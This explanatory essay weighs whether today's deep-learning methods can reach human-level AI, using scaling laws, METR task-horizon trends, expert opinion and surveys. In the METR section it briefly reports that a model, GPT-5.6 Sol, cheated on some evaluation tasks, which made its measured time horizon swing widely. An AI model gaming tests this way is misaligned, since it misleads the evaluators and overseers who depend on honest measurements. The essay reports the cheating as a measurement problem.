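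After six failed paradigms, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 12.5% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 7. Passing one test raises the odds to 4 to 7, or 36%. Passing three independent tests raises them to 64 to 7, or 90%. The other counts of paradigms give similar results.

| Failed paradigms | Before any test | After one pass | After three independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 97% |
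| 3 | 20% | 50% | 94% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 36% | 90% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 27% | 85% |

After three passes, the dispute over whether one or ten paradigms have failed hardly matters. Bad results change the estimate just as quickly. Under the same assumptions, three independent failures would bring the chance below 1% in every row.

Real tests are seldom this informative, though. If one improvement in training lets a model pass all three, the passes are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A method that will never reach human level may also be excellent at mathematics or programming. If such a method had a 60% chance of passing each test instead of 20%, a pass would multiply the odds by only 4/3. Three passes would then raise the probability from 12.5% to about 25%, which is lower than a single pass on the more informative test raised it.

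## How does the present case differ from the earlier ones?

The more closely deep learning resembles the earlier methods that failed, the more we can learn about it from their failures. Five differences seem to matter most.

| Feature | Symbolic AI and expert systems | Early neural networks | Today's large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks one system can do | One field, such as infections or computer orders | One recognition task | Writing, translation, programming, mathematics and unfamiliar games |
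| Where the skill comes from | Rules that people wrote | Learning from a few hundred or thousand examples | Learning from trillions of words, then from trial and error |
| Measured trends | None that linked effort to general ability | None | Scaling laws, and the length of tasks that AI can finish |
| Use outside the laboratory | Several hundred systems in the mid-1980s | A few | Everyday use by a large part of the public |
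| Share in AI research | Almost none | None | Writing code and running experiments |

Breadth is probably the most important difference, because human-level AI has to do every intellectual task. MYCIN, which recommended treatments for infections, and R1, which configured computers, both consisted of IF/THEN rules, but neither could do the other's task. Newell and Simon intended the General Problem Solver for problems of every kind, but a person first had to turn each problem into a goal and a list of legal moves. A user can ask a language model about a contract, a proof and a recipe in plain English in the same conversation.

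Learning makes it much easier for one system to cover many fields. Each new expert system needed its own interviews with specialists, whereas a language model acquires most of its skills from the same text in the same training run. This difference has shrunk somewhat since 2020, though. Developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and they pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write tasks and grade answers. These specialists supply tasks and grades instead of rules, but developers are again going from field to field. If a model needed separate training for every kind of work, it would have some of the same trouble as expert systems.

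Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, and its adoption has reached nearly 53%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* puts adoption among organizations at 88%. Wide adoption is weak evidence that the methods are enough for human-level AI, since R1 was useful too. But it means far more people are finding the weaknesses of language models, and far more money is available to fix them, than was the case with Cyc.

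### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a neural network will do from its size and the amount of data it learns from. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to more than 400 language models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%.

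DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much computation. Its loss would be

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Another hundredfold increase in compute would bring the loss to about 1.75. Each such increase roughly halves the remaining distance to 1.69, the lowest loss the formula allows. Progress is therefore predictable, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last.

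Nobody knows which loss, if any, corresponds to human-level AI. The formula covers only the initial training on text, and a model can get steadily better at predicting words while a particular skill hardly improves, as happened for years with Chollet's puzzles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies showing that average results across many tests follow computation fairly well. Genewein and colleagues add that simple scaling laws sometimes break down. Even so, this evidence is much better than what the founders of earlier paradigms had. Lenat could count the rules in Cyc, but he had no way to calculate how much another million would improve the program.

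### How long a task can AI finish?

A second trend is closer to what people want from AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. In METR's original model, the chance of success on a task that takes people t hours has the form

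1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>),

where h is the 50% horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, an agent will succeed at half of all 40-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks. So it matters a great deal which success rate a headline uses.

In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in November. Recent models such as GPT-6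 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Going from five hours to a 40-hour week took three doublings in about ten months, which fits the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal gives. In January, METR (2026) published a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about 6.4 months, so the trend has sped up.

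The individual numbers are uncertain, however. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite used before the November update took people 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these measurements robust.

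The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The analysis could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

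### AI's part in AI research

AI now does a noticeable share of AI research, which was not true of any earlier paradigm. Lenat's program Eurisko invented some of its own rules of thumb in the early 1980s, but people did nearly all the research on it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated "research intern". It can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

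METR investigated how much this speeds up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the increase. But outsiders can hardly check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

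If the estimate is roughly right, the past is a poorer guide to how long it will take to find a missing idea. It took decades to find a good way to train hidden units in neural networks, partly because few people were looking. A laboratory that can run many more experiments might find a comparable idea sooner. But running experiments faster may not help much if nobody knows which ones to run, and choosing them is the part of the work that people still do.

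### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus's comparison between climbing a tree and reaching the moon applies to all these trends. It illustrates the first-step fallacy, the assumption that any impressive advance lies on a continuous path to human-level AI, so that only more of the same is needed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed this fallacy first of four in her 2021 paper on why AI is harder than people think. Her examples included Deep Blue, IBM's *Jeopardy!* program Watson, and GPT-3, which people had all described as first steps toward something much more general.

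METR's chart could encourage the same mistake. Equal distances on the chart are not equally hard to cover, so a straight line from one-minute tasks to one-week tasks may not continue to one-year tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, which is reassuring for the trend, but the data contain few very long tasks.

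A year's work also differs in kind from fifty separate weeks. Someone has to decide what is worth doing, notice in March that January's plan was wrong, and remember why. METR has begun to test this kind of judgment by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That looks more like slow progress than like Dreyfus's discontinuity.

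Some first steps do lead to the goal, so naming the fallacy doesn't show that anyone is committing it. Rosenblatt's perceptron was an early step toward networks that recognize faces. But building those networks also took backpropagation, so a method can be on the right path and still need another idea.

### Tests and real work

The gap between tests and real work is an old problem. MYCIN did well on written summaries of cases that doctors had already examined, and R1 did worse in the factory than DEC staff expected. OpenAI's figures on its own research show a similar gap today. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They monitor training runs well but fail 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. Since agents complete just under half of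 the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on this work is probably no more than a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case against extrapolating from those tests. Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from a general index of AI test scores. For September 2026, the index implied that the best models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were only about

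26.7 / 133 ≈ 0.20 hours, or 12 minutes,

and 9 minutes.

Part of the gap is due to Naam's choice of models. The 26.7 hours belong to the best models anywhere, and when he used the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some real tasks may also be impossible or badly described, in which case a person would fail at them too. Measuring at an 80% success rate also exaggerates the contrast. If agents at OpenAI reach 80% only on 12-minute tasks but still finish nearly half of those that take hours, then length is not the main reason they fail. They probably fail because they misunderstand what a colleague wants or don't know how the company does things. More training may fix much of this, but we can't tell how soon from a chart of task lengths.

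*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Yet the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, had risen from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to OODA Loop.

### The pressure to overclaim

Companies with AI to sell have always had a reason to exaggerate. DEC advertised R1's savings while selling computers for AI, and the vendors of expert-system shells helped inflate forecasts for their own market. Far more money is at stake now. Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025, according to Stanford's AI100 report (summarized in Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The report also says that AI "is not yet paying its way", so investors are paying largely for what they expect it to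 do later.

This is a good reason to discount what executives say about AGI and to be wary of results that only the company can check. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the main results in mathematics, since people outside Anthropic, including the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, have confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with their own computer checks. Companies also publish unflattering numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second November post subtitled "The jagged frontier", supplied many of the figures that Naam uses against the optimists.

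### DeepMind's case for assuming continuation

Shah and colleagues, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, make the most careful argument that today's methods will continue. To plan for AGI's dangers, they had to assume something about how it would be built. They assumed that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way to improve AI for the foreseeable future, and their argument mainly covers the five years to 2030.

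They define the paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. Then they consider two ways they could be wrong.

The first objection is that progress will stall before AI becomes dangerously capable. Shah and colleagues reply that more computation, more data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, that all of these can plausibly keep growing at the same rate until 2030, and that this growth will probably keep producing better systems. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If that continues, a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Shah and colleagues rely on a detailed Epoch AI study of electricity, chips, data and the minimum time that signals need to pass through a network,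 which concluded that none of them would stop growth at this rate.

The second possibility is that a new paradigm replaces the current one. They reply that a rival would start far behind in money and trained people, that investors have little reason to fund one while current methods keep improving, and that no mature rival shows similar promise. However, they acknowledge that if the cost of each new model keeps rising exponentially, a cheaper alternative becomes more and more attractive.

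The replies about a wall are fairly strong, though the AI100 panel judged in November 2026 that new high-quality data was already running short. The replies about replacement are weaker evidence than they look. Symbolic AI also had most of the money and trained people in about 1970, and Newell and Simon cited the lack of a competing theory in its favor. These advantages explain why a field keeps using a method, but they don't show that the method is enough. Shah and colleagues themselves call their argument about rivals "not decisive" and mention that history contains many paradigm shifts.

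Their definition also makes the assumption easy to satisfy. Their examples of what would violate it are systems that hardly learn at all and human brains copied into computers, so almost any new kind of neural network would count as a continuation. They say that a model may need "significant architectural innovation" before it can reason its way to powerful new concepts during use, as people can. A skeptic could accept most of this and still think that human-level AI requires a fundamentally new idea.

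Genewein and colleagues, also at DeepMind, were less committed in 2026. They found it credible that effective compute would grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, but thought the current paradigm might equally run into its "natural" limits by then.

### Who thinks something new is needed?

The heads of some leading companies are more confident. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" in the traditional sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has held since 2017 that computation, good data and a training goal that scales matter much more than clever new techniques. In early 2026 he said that reinforcement learning was following the same pattern as training on text. Both men expect progress to come from scaling plus a great deal of further, ordinary engineering. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has been more cautious, saying that one or two more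 breakthroughs may be necessary.

Several of the field's best-known researchers disagree with Altman and Amodei, but they don't agree on what is missing.

| Researcher | What he thinks is missing | Would it be a new paradigm for Shah and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Sutton | Agents that pursue goals and learn continually from their own experience | Probably not, because it is learning at scale |
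| Yann LeCun | Systems that learn how the world behaves and plan with that knowledge | Probably not, because they are trained neural networks |
| Ilya Sutskever | Learning that generalizes as well as people's does | Impossible to say until somebody finds it |
| François Chollet | Programs that a search constructs for each new problem, with deep learning as a guide | Probably not, because it combines learning and search |

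In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton criticized large language models, although many had taken his *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for them. He said they learn to imitate what people say and have no goal in the world, so nothing that happens to them counts as success or failure, and they don't learn from it as an animal does. He thinks a method that learns from experience would scale better because it would not depend on human text. The current use of reinforcement learning goes part of the way toward this, but a model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use.

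LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. He wants a system to predict what matters and ignore the rest. When a glass falls off a table, for example, the system should predict that the glass will break, but not where each splinter will land. He thinks predicting words, or every pixel of a video, is the wrong way to learn this.

Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, was one of the strongest believers in scaling. 2ooks' *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm* summarizes a late 2025 interview in which he argued that training on internet text had reached its limit, since there is only one internet, and that further progress would need new research, including models that learn while people use them. He was struck that models can do very well on difficult tests and then make mistakes that a person with the same knowledge would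 not. His change of mind deserves some weight because he had good reasons to want scaling to work, but he now runs a company that is betting on new research.

Chollet co-founded the lab Ndea in 2025 to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that solves a problem. He expects the combination to need far fewer examples than deep learning alone. The latest ARC results make his view harder to assess, because language models now write and test small programs as they work. Ordinary training may therefore be giving them something like the program synthesis he thinks deep learning lacks.

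As the table shows, three of these four proposals would fit within the current paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it. Sutton and LeCun would object to having their work counted as a success for large language models, with some reason, because both reject the approach the companies are spending most of their money on. But under a broad definition of the paradigm, either of them could be entirely right and deep learning would still have been enough.

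Opinions can also change quickly. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents were poor and would take about a decade to get right. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). He was judging how useful the agents were, not whether they would lead to human-level AI. Still, such a quick revision by a leading expert is a reason not to put much weight on any single statement.

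### What surveys measured

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American scientific society for the field, published the most-quoted survey on this subject. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics. Of all respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

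Saying that scaling alone is unlikely to work doesn't imply a rejection of deep learning, though people often cite the result that way, or doubt about whether current machine-learning paradigms are sufficient, as AAAI's own report interpreted it. A researcher who expects transformers to reach human level once they have better memory would give that answer, and so would one who thinks the field must start again from nothing. The survey didn't measure how many of the 76% held either view. The respondents were also a small, self-selected part of a large field, and they answered well before the mathematical results of 2026.

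Stanford's AI100 report, published in November 2026, is similarly ambiguous. It is a joint assessment by a panel of 12 experts, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, rather than a poll. According to Constantin, the panel thinks that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now short of good data, and that computation for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. These are all ordinary improvements by the standard of Genewein and colleagues, so the panel's view counts against relying on scaling alone, but hardly at all against deep learning.

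Surveys would be more useful if they asked separately whether scaling alone would be enough, whether scaling plus ordinary improvements would be enough, and whether a fundamentally new idea is needed, with examples of what would count as new. Researchers could then compare the answers with what happened.

### Planning for a method without believing in it

Paul Christiano's 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment* argued that it can be reasonable to prepare for current methods to reach human level, even for people who think they probably won't. If developers built AGI without a fundamentally new idea, which he calls prosaic AGI, they would not necessarily learn how to make it safe. Waiting to solve that problem until we know what AGI looks like would then be a mistake, because we may already roughly know. Researchers can also experiment on today's methods, which they can't do with a method nobody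 has discovered.

How likely current methods have to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose a safety program costs 1 unit, and would prevent a tenth of a loss of 100 if current methods reach human level. If the chance of that is p, the program is worth

p × 0.1 × 100 = 10p,

which is more than it costs whenever p is above 10%. An investor is in a different position. Suppose a data center costs 100, and will earn 150 if current methods reach human level but only 40 if they don't. It breaks even when

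150p + 40(1 − p) = 100,

or p ≈ 55%. Someone who puts the chance at 20% should therefore pay for the safety program but not for the data center.

The argument fails if the chance is small enough, and money spent preparing for one method is not available for others. In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs (2026) considers it plausible that AI will stall at about its present level until 2030, and also plausible that it will broadly surpass people by then. A government that accepts this range has to prepare for both outcomes.

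Shah and colleagues also considered how being wrong would affect their plans. If current methods stalled, much of their work would matter less, but the danger it was meant to prevent would also be smaller. If a new paradigm replaced them, AI could become dangerous in ways that many of their safety methods were not designed to handle, and they would have to rethink their whole approach.
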